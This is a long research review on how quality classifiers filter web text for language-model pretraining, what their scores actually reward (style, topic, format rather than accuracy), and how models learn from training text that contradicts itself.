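For each filter, Wettig and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens. This makes the comparison fair, but it means that they didn't use FineWeb-Edu's normal cut-off of 3. Since 30 billion is 15% of 200 billion, a filter that ignored format would keep about 15% of each format. The published shares let us work out what the two filters actually kept:

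- Comment sections make up 8.3% of the corpus, or 16.6 billion tokens. They make up 4.4% of FineWeb-Edu's selection, which is 1.32 billion tokens, and 1.32 / 16.6 is about 8%. They make up 12.4% of DCLM's selection, which is 3.72 billion tokens, and 3.72 / 16.6 is about 22%.
- Q&A forums make up 0.8% of the corpus, or 1.6 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu's selection is 1.2% Q&A forums, or 0.36 billion tokens, and 0.36 / 1.6 is about 22%. DCLM's is 2.6%, or 0.78 billion tokens, and 0.78 / 1.6 is about 49%.

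The same calculation for some other formats puts these figures in context:

| Format | Share of corpus | Share of FineWeb-Edu selection | Share of DCLM selection | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 22% | 49% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 28% | 21% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
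| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 6% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5% | 4% |

The Q&A figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded. If the true share of the corpus were 0.75% or 0.85% instead of 0.8%, DCLM's 49% would become 52% or 46%. The distinction between the two forum formats is also unclear, so adding them together is safer. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of the combined text and DCLM about 25%. A selection of 30 billion tokens would contain 1.7 billion tokens of forum and comment text if FineWeb-Edu chose it and 4.5 billion if DCLM did.

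DCLM's high figures probably come largely from its ELI5 examples, which are forum posts. But none of these studies removed ELI5 from the examples and repeated the count, and OpenHermes also consists of questions and answers. The low figure for news fits the odd results in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*.

Both filters keep a larger fraction of Q&A forums than of comment sections, but comment sections are so much more common that they still make up more of the selected text. DCLM's selection has almost five times as much text from comment sections as from Q&A forums.

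Penedo and colleagues compared a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the unfiltered FineWeb, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The FineWeb-Edu model did worse on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8) and slightly better on Stack Exchange (8.9 against 9.1). So the filter had changed what the models learned about each kind of forum, in the direction the retention figures would suggest.

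### Which threads within a format?

A filter can improve a model by changing how much of each topic and format the model trains on, or by picking better pages within them. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by retraining. For each filter, they built a second training set with the same proportion of every topic-and-format combination as the filter's selection, but drew the pages within each combination at random. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on each set and averaged their scores on nine tests:

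| Training set | Average score | Share of the filter's gain | Perplexity on unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6 | None | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu selection | 54.2 | 100% | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages | 53.8 | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM selection | 55.1 | 100% | 14.0 |
| DCLM's mix, random pages | 52.8 | 35% | 12.5 |

FineWeb-Edu's selection gained 2.6 points over random pages, and copying its mix alone gained 2.2. DCLM's selection gained 3.5 points, and copying its mix gained only 1.2. (The percentages are the published ones, and the rounded scores give almost the same results.)

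Most of DCLM's benefit, then, depends on which pages it picks within a topic and format. It doesn't choose the 22% of comment-section text it keeps at random, so the amount of forum text in a corpus is a poor guide to which threads are in it. The experiment replaced pages in every format at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from picking particular forum threads. The categories are also broad. A patient explanation of a physics problem and an argument about electric cars might both be classed as comment sections about science and technology, and a finer set of formats might account for more of DCLM's gain.

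Wettig and colleagues mention that their categories miss spelling mistakes and factual errors, which a filter might detect on individual pages. The fastText formula makes a classifier more likely to catch the spelling mistakes. A misspelled word can have its own vector, and the classifier can learn that the word is rare in OpenHermes. A factual error usually consists of ordinary words wrongly arranged, as in the reply that swaps tilt and distance.

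FineWeb-Edu's choices within a format can still matter despite the 84% figure. In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues gave all three methods the same mix of topics and formats. Random pages then averaged 54.6, FineWeb-Edu's highest-scoring pages 56.2 and DCLM's 56.1. The perplexity figures also show that FineWeb-Edu's selection differs much more from ordinary web text than random pages in the same proportions do, so training sets that produce similar test scores can still contain quite different forum threads.

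### Different tests favor different amounts of forum text

Wettig and colleagues also looked for the mix of formats that would give the best results on a given test. They trained 512 tiny models, each with 50 million parameters, on different random mixes and measured how well each model predicted the test's correct answers. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts a score from a mix, and used it to search for the mix with the best predicted score. They did this for MMLU and for HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

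The best mix for MMLU raised the share of Q&A forums from 0.8% to 2.4% and left comment sections almost unchanged at 8.7%. The best mix for HellaSwag cut Q&A forums to 0.5% and comment sections to 4.8%, and raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%. Whether a developer decided to add or remove Q&A text would therefore depend on which of the two benchmarks they used to measure quality.

The researchers then trained larger models on mixes of topics and formats tuned in this way. The mix for MMLU raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 33.2% but lowered HellaSwag from 57.5% to 54.1%. The mix for HellaSwag raised that score to 61.4% and left MMLU at 30.2%. FineWeb-Edu had a similar trade-off, raising MMLU to 34.3% but scoring 56.0% on HellaSwag, lower than random pages. Penedo and colleagues had also seen this problem, and chose the cut-off of 3 partly to limit the drop in HellaSwag.

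These mixes changed many topics and formats at once, so the scores don't isolate the effect of Q&A forums. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. The weight for Q&A forums is probably one of the less certain weights, since the format makes up less than 1% of the corpus.

A classifier that favors questions and answers may also favor pages that contain test questions. *Gaperon* ranked documents with four quality classifiers to see where leaked test questions would rank. The DCLM classifier ranked them so high that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as likely to appear in training. This is roughly the largest increase possible, because keeping one twentieth of the corpus makes whatever remains at most 20 times as common. *Gaperon*'s own classifier, trained on different examples,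 had no significant effect of this kind.

Li and colleagues checked whether leaked test questions explained their results. They searched their filtered corpus for pages that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and trained a new model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% without the deletion, and 78.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 77.9%. Their search would have missed reworded questions, but word-for-word leaks evidently don't explain the classifier's gains on these two tests.

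## Do quality scores measure accuracy, or style and social origin?

Developers usually judge a quality filter by how well models do on benchmarks after training on the pages it keeps, but those results don't show what the filter's scores measure. To find out, researchers have run filters on text for which they already knew, for example, where the writers lived or how reliable the publisher was.

### Whose writing scores well

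For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier that favored pages resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million words of text from these kinds of sources and 240 million words of ordinary web pages, and it classified 91.7% of new text correctly.

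They then scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The score is the estimated probability that an article belongs with the high-quality examples. School newspapers are useful here because they are all the same kind of publication, and census data show how the areas around the schools differ.

The researchers compared the average scores of 968 schools using a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was small. Scores were 1 percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, and also where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. A school in an entirely urban county would score about 7 points higher than a similar school in an entirely rural one. Together, the features explained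 only 14% of the variation between schools. When the researchers added the local Republican vote share to the regression, the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant, so the data can't cleanly separate wealth, geography and politics.

Topic had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. A chatty interview with a graduating student scored 0.1%, while a report on the football player Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign scored 99%. The researchers didn't adjust for topic when they compared schools, so some of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what students there write about.

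Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page and used those pages to work out who ran each site and where. They then ran another page from each site through ten filters. Six were quality filters, including the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier and the Gopher rules, and four were tests for English.

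Topic again mattered more than most other features for the quality classifiers. Lucy and colleagues simulated keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages and, separately, removing only the lowest-scoring tenth. A filter that ignored the writer's occupation would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages in the first simulation and remove about 10% in the second. The GPT-3 classifier kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites and removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites. All five quality filters that use a trained model gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

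But the filters didn't consistently favor richer or more powerful writers. Nearly every filter favored individuals over organizations, even among sites on the same topic, although the researchers had expected organizations to score higher because they can pay for editing. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', probably in part because organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely as pages from Northern Europe to fail one of the English tests, partly because some Eastern Asian pages mixed English with another language.

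In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. In "He be driving", for example, "be" indicates a habit. The researchers used an automatic detector to select web documents likely to be in this variety, and an equal number likely to be in the mainstream English of white Americans. The filters included the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, as well as tests for English and for toxic language. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia's articles are in mainstream English.

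The detector's errors make this result hard to interpret. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check some of its selections from the C4 corpus. The speakers found features of African American Language in only 31% of the texts that the detector rated 80 to 90% likely to be in it, and in 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the mistaken selections were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter ought to score low. The filter experiment used the same detector, with a cut-off of 80%, on a different corpus, so some of the gap may come from similar junk. The researchers also scored genuine conversations, song lyrics and tweets, but had no matching mainstream texts for comparison.

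### Reliable and unreliable news

None of these comparisons tests whether scores track accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues tested this using news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for factual reliability. They used the GPT-3 classifier to score about 9,900 articles from highly rated outlets and 7,700 from low-rated ones. If the score measured accuracy, the articles from highly rated outlets should have scored higher.

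They compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test calculates the share of each group that scores below each possible cut-off, then finds the largest difference between the two shares (D). The p-value was 0.085, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance 8.5% of the time if the two groups had the same distribution of scores. Researchers usually conclude that two groups differ only if this figure is below 5%.

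Sometimes a test finds no difference because the sample is too small. We can check this using the standard approximation for large samples, where n and m are the sizes of the two groups:

p ≈ 2e^(−2D²nm/(n + m))

With n = 9,900, m = 7,700 and p = 0.085, D is about 0.019. So at any cut-off, the shares of the two groups that the filter keeps would differ by at most about 2 percentage points. Even if a larger sample made that difference statistically significant, it would be too small to help much in removing false news.

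Some of the high-scoring articles contained serious falsehoods. One that accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people to death scored 93%. Another scored 98%; it described COVID-19 as a "so-called" pandemic and accused members of the global elite of wanting to "cull the masses".

The test has two limitations. The reliability ratings apply to outlets, and an unreliable outlet may publish many accurate articles, which would make the two groups more alike in accuracy. All the articles were also news, which this classifier generally scores highly. The classifier might still give higher scores to accurate pages across the whole web, where spam and encyclopedia articles differ in both style and accuracy. But the test does show that, among articles in a similar style, the score is almost no help in predicting whether the publisher is reliable.

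The score was also a poor measure of how well people write. Gururangan and colleagues used the classifier to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The correlation between its scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The classifier's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are had an average score of 74%, while essays about whether understanding ideas matters more than learning facts averaged 4%.

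### The same page in Wikipedia style

Comparing different pages doesn't show whether a filter is responding to their style or their content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tried to change only the style by having the language model Qwen 2.5 rewrite 100,000 random pages from the FineWeb corpus in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

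They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA that use the same scale from 0 to 5:

| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages that rose from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

At the usual cut-off of 3, the pages in the last column were rejected before rewriting and accepted afterwards. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. The researchers also sorted pages into 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in all of them.

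A rewritten page can deserve a higher score, since rewriting can put a muddled page in order and the FineWeb-Edu criteria reward coherence. But this doesn't easily explain some of the examples. In one, someone writes enthusiastically about a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version has section-heading markup and begins "A user recently prepared a cup of tea", but contains much the same information about chocolate and steeping times. Its FineWeb-Edu score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the filter would now accept it as educational. The score for a worksheet on binary code, which already read like teaching material, barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15.

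The researchers then checked whether the problem began with the language model that supplies the scores for training these classifiers. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu criteria. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, which is closely related to the model that Penedo and colleagues used. This suggests that the training scores are too high. It doesn't show how large the gap is for a typical page, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. The lower ratings aren't evidence of factual errors, since accuracy isn't one of the criteria.

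In the Wikipedia-style experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not check how faithfully Qwen kept the facts, and they acknowledge that some of the rewriting must be inaccurate. The classifiers still preferred Qwen's versions, despite any errors it introduced.

One response to these problems is to replace the single score with several. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (*propella-1*, 2026) trained models to label each page for 18 properties, including reasoning, educational value and commercial bias. They used these labels to audit Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus that sorts pages into five quality tiers, and found marketing pages and pages with little information even in the "high" tier. But none of the 18 properties is factual accuracy, and the one called "content quality" covers writing and presentation.

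Checking one classifier against another can miss a bias they share. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus of machine-written text that propella-1 rated highly. To check that these ratings didn't just reflect a bias toward encyclopedic style, the researchers also scored SYNTH with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. SYNTH had the highest average score of six corpora, at 2.23. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's results show that the FineWeb-Edu classifier also rewards encyclopedic style, so its high score for SYNTH doesn't rule out that bias in propella-1's ratings.

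### Why high-scoring pages don't match the examples

Many classifiers learn from a set of high-quality examples, as DCLM's did from OpenHermes and popular Reddit answers. It seems natural to assume that such a filter helps by selecting pages like those examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that this is only partly true. (They first released the paper as *The Data-Quality Illusion* and presented it under the newer title at the ICML conference in 2026.)

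They started with a formula. If a classifier works perfectly and trains on equal numbers of high-quality examples and ordinary web pages, its score for a page x is:

s(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_W(x))

Here p_H(x) is how common such a page is among the high-quality examples, and p_W(x) is how common it is on the web. If chatty explanations make up 4% of both, they score 4 / (4 + 4), or 50%. If formal worked solutions make up 1% of the examples and 0.1% of the web, they score 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. The filter will take the worked solutions first, even though the examples contain four times as many chatty explanations. To score well, a page has to resemble the examples and also differ from ordinary web text.

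Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with varying strictness, using different sets of high-quality examples. Stricter filtering generally improved results on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the text of the high-quality examples. With most sets, including DCLM's combination of OpenHermes and Reddit answers, moderate filtering improved these predictions but stricter filtering made them worse. With two sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The one exception was the set of ARC-Easy questions, where stricter filtering improved both the test results and the predictions.

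To see why, the researchers divided one set, KnowledgePile, into ten equal groups by the classifier's scores. As they made the filter stricter, models kept getting better at predicting the top group but got much worse at predicting the bottom one. The filter was in effect discarding those of its own high-quality examples that looked most like the rest of the web. These examples were also less like the ARC-Easy questions, which explains how test results could improve while predictions of the whole set got worse.

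Filtered text can be better for training than the examples used to train the filter. The researchers used a classifier to select the best-scoring 20% of a web corpus, which gave them enough text to train a model on directly. That model reached an accuracy of 50.1%. They then used the same text as the examples for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages according to that classifier reached 53.8%.

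The choice of examples can also bias a classifier in unintended ways. When the examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, the classifier favored short pages because OpenOrca's texts are short. This bias disappeared only when the researchers trained the classifier on web pages of similar length. The GPT-3 classifier, also meant to measure quality, instead gave higher scores to longer school newspaper articles.

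Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of quality. If one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should sometimes predict the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does, because training is imperfect and clean text is easier to learn from. They confirmed that this happens by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on sets with fewer shuffled documents generally did better even on sets with more of them. When they ranked text by classifier score instead, they found no consistent pattern of this kind. Text with middling scores was more useful by this test than the bottom 30% or the top 5%, perhaps because it was more varied.

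### What can be said for the scores

Developers could reasonably answer that they never meant these scores to measure truth. They need to pick useful pages from billions without much computation, and the filters do this well. Idahl and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu needs about an eighth as many training tokens as the next-best open dataset to reach the same MMLU score. Nait Saada and colleagues accept that filtering reliably improves test results, but conclude that it should be seen only as "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

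Those evaluations do give accuracy some indirect influence. MMLU and ARC-Easy questions have right answers, so a model trained on mostly false science pages would probably score badly, and developers would drop the filter that selected them. But the tests cover only some subjects, and a model can get a question right even if some pages in its training text give the wrong answer. A filter could therefore raise the average score while letting through many copies of a misconception that the tests don't cover.

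Style may also be a fair guide to accuracy. People who write carefully may also check their facts, and editors often correct both. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, classes factual errors, bad grammar and inconsistent formatting as "low-quality data". If these faults usually occur together, a filter that detects bad grammar will also remove some false claims. The news test is evidence against a close link between style and accuracy among professional-looking articles, but the link could be stronger across types of page. Encyclopedia articles are probably more accurate than anonymous product reviews, and the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps far more of the encyclopedia articles.

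Some newer systems, like *Edu-QuRating*, explicitly include accuracy in their criteria. The prompt that produced the training labels for *Gaperon*'s classifier lists accuracy alongside clarity, coherence and grammar. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), which uses a language model to find problems in training data, includes "factually sound" in its definition of quality. These criteria are better than ones that don't mention accuracy, but good grammar can still make up for a false claim when a text gets a single overall score.

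### Casual right answers and polished wrong ones

These audits suggest that a forum answer can score lower for its casual style even when its content is correct. The GPT-3 classifier gave lower scores to first-person and short texts, and quick replies on a homework board are often both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored the tea review much higher once it no longer read like a personal post. The penalty probably isn't universal, though, since DCLM's classifier keeps more forum text than FineWeb-Edu's does.

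A polished style can also raise a wrong answer's score. If Qwen rewrote the invented reply about the seasons under Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's instructions, it would have to keep the claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun in June. The new version would sound more like an encyclopedia and probably score higher. Some of their 100,000 pages must have contained false claims, but the researchers didn't identify those pages or report their scores separately.

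None of these audits compared quality scores with the correctness of individual forum or homework answers. The news test came closest, but it used ratings of whole outlets and a classifier from 2020. A direct test would use questions with known answers and score four versions of each reply: casual and right, casual and wrong, polished and right, polished and wrong. Comparing the scores would show how much a filter responds to style and how much to correctness. DCLM's classifier, which largely ignores word order, would probably respond very little to correctness. FineWeb-Edu's result is harder to predict.

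Researchers could also start with answers that people have already checked, such as Chen and colleagues' 1,429 Stack Overflow answers, which have labels for secure and insecure code. Scoring these answers with the two public classifiers would show whether quality scores identify the secure ones any better than votes do.

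## What does a model learn when its training text contradicts itself?

Any large training corpus contains pages that disagree. During pretraining, a model's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) depends only on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and not on whether the sentence was true. Suppose 1,000 pages explain why summer is hotter, 700 by the Earth's distance from the Sun and 300 by the tilt of its axis, and nothing else on a page hints at which explanation is coming. If a model gives "distance" a probability of q, its average loss in bits is:

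L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when q = 0.7. A model that gave the correct explanation a probability of 95% would have a loss of 3.05 bits. So training pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training text, even when the majority is wrong.

Models often give the true answer to questions that many web pages get wrong. One possible reason is that wrong answers vary more than right ones. Another is that pages contain hints, such as the site, the style or nearby claims, that help a model predict whether the writer will be right.

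### Falsehoods that models copy

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because it is likely under the training text. They contrasted this with ordinary failures to learn, such as when GPT-3 answered 14812 for 1241 × 123 because it had not learned to multiply. More training should fix that mistake, but it could make a model more likely to repeat a popular superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

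TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. While writing 437 of them, the researchers threw out any question that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the test was deliberately hard for that model. GPT-3's best result was 58% truthful answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

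Part of this trend comes from the scoring, which counted "No comment" and true but irrelevant answers as truthful. Small models often gave answers with little substance. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that didn't allow such answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite a follow-up that found a U-shaped curve, with truthfulness falling as models grew and then rising again beyond a certain size. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model about claims that professional fact-checkers had judged true or false. The average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims rose from 51% for the smallest model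 to 80% for the largest. All of the gain came from true claims, where accuracy rose from 5% to 83%. Accuracy on false claims fell from 96% to 77%, because the smallest model had answered "no" to almost everything.

More recently, *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, scored about 85% on TruthfulQA. The model could use retrieved documents and had been through post-training, so we can't infer from its score what it learned from contradictory web pages. To find that out, researchers have trained models on text whose contradictions they control.

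### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, as when a student sometimes miscopies a digit. In another they were coherent, meaning that a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem, as when a student always expands (a + b)² as a² + b².

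The obvious test is to check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one, but it can mislead. Suppose half the text gives the right answer and the other half is spread evenly over four wrong answers. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The right answer wins every comparison by four to one, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

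share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

In the example, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. A share above 50% means the model favors the correct answer more than its training text does.

With random errors, the share was 59.0% for a model with 86 million parameters. The effect looked much larger on the simpler test, where the correct solution beat the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. With coherent errors, the share was 48.8%. Shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities, but the share was still only 49.3% when Krestnikov counted only problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length. The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in this experiment.

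A further corpus made the errors varied but predictable. The last digit of one number in the problem determined how far off the answer was, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. These are the shares for two larger models on problems they had not seen in training:

| Wrong solutions in the training text | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |
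| Random errors | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Errors predictable from one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit pointed to, so the last row doesn't mean that the models preferred the false system. The low share in that row came from other wrong answers, and Krestnikov couldn't determine whether the models were drifting toward falsehood or were just less sure of the right answer.

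Random errors also cut the correct answer's share sharply, from nearly 100% to about 55%, only slightly above what copying frequencies would give. But users see only the answer a model writes. When the 86-million-parameter models had to write out their most likely solution, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. Some of this gap probably arises because random errors are split among many different wrong answers. If 30% of pages give the right answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each wrong answer appears on only 7% of pages, so the most likely answer from a model that only copies frequencies is still correct.

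When an error is coherent, the model's preference depends heavily on which rule most of the solutions follow. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so these figures can't have been affected by errors being split among several answers.

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer presents as a finding. A consistent rule takes less space to store than a long list of unrelated mistakes, so a model that compresses its training text might favor truth over random errors. The main evidence in the paper's first version was that adding a second false rule raised the correct solution's win rate from 47% to 79%. But the correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came entirely from splitting the errors between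 two rules.

The result for coherent errors also has an exception. When one false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, the correct answer still scored 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. In an experiment closer to ordinary text, consistently swapping names in Wikipedia paragraphs (every "France" became "Japan") did remove the preference for the true version, which models chose in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

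### Writers who are usually right

In these corpora, nothing in a problem indicated whether a correct or a wrong solution would follow. Real pages contain many such clues, and Joshi and colleagues proposed that models use them to group writers into "personas". Writers who tend to be truthful share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If a passage resembles their writing, the model continues it as they would, usually with something true.

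Joshi and colleagues tested this with invented arithmetic, in which each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, while writers who had it wrong would subtract and get 1. The researchers trained small models on equations from seven writers, A to G, and four operators, with each equation labeled with its writer. Writers D to G never used the fourth operator, so a model had to predict what they would do with it.

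In one version of the text, writers A and B were truthful about all four operators, meaning they usually gave the true result, and C was untruthful about all four. On the fourth operator, the model then predicted true answers for G, who had been truthful about the other three, and false answers for D, who had been untruthful about them. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model had still seen true answers for every operator, but it predicted false answers for G because the writer most similar to G was wrong about the fourth operator. To extend G's truthfulness to a new operator, the model needed a group of writers who were truthful about all four, in addition to true answers for each operator.

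The models seemed to compute both answers before outputting one. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) could recover both the true and the false result far more accurately than the result of an unrelated operation. If large models work this way too, later training could make them more truthful just by changing which answer they output.

Evidence from a real assistant model, Alpaca, is more mixed. Joshi and colleagues trained it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and its truthfulness on other TruthfulQA questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on ordinary trivia questions gave no such gain. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to say "no". On a different set of 83 misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a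 clearer effect on that second set, lowering truthfulness to 31%.

The persona account may fit a homework forum badly, because the same student can be right about fractions and wrong about the seasons in the same chatty style. That is closer to the version of the experiment with no truthful group. An encyclopedia gives a model a much better clue about whether a statement is true.

### True statements next to other true statements

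Researchers have repeatedly found that large models represent true and false statements differently, and that a linear probe can detect the difference across many subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on writing style. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model can predict the next claim better by representing whether the last one was true.

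They built a toy corpus in which each passage made two claims, each giving a subject and an attribute, such as a city's country. With probability ρ both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. Suppose ρ is 0.5. A model that ignores the first claim can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about 50% every time. A model that recognizes the first claim as true can raise this to nearly 100%, and after a false first claim it can spread its probability over all the attributes. With a very large number of possible attributes, the saving in loss is:

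H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saving is 1 bit per passage when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. The smaller saving was still enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true passages from false ones. With 99% true passages, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and at first it still predicted the correct attribute in false passages. After about 7,500 steps, a probe could suddenly separate true from false passages, and around the same time the model stopped predicting a correct attribute after a false claim.

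Ravfogel and colleagues saw related behavior in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on real text. It gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after true sentences as after false ones. When they shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the probability of correct answers tended to rise, even after false sentences.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. The researchers used news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false, and found that two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike was called off, the strike would be labeled false, so the result doesn't show that inaccurate claims cluster.

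Forum threads may also break the pattern, because people post corrections directly below mistakes. More importantly, "true" in the toy corpus just means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If most pages in a corpus repeated a misconception, the same process could teach a model to treat it as true and the correction as false.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model can also use a source's name as a clue to its reliability. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two made-up news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each one. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one source or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20. When TechNews had matched 75% of the unsourced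 descriptions, the model repeated TechNews's version 92% of the time, and when TechNews had matched 90%, it did so 100% of the time. This tested only recall, and early attempts to test whether the model would also act on the descriptions were inconclusive.

A stronger claim is that a model's earlier training on a source changes how much it learns from that source later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people random aliases. They might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, for example, and separately ask what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, while definitions with the other tag never did.

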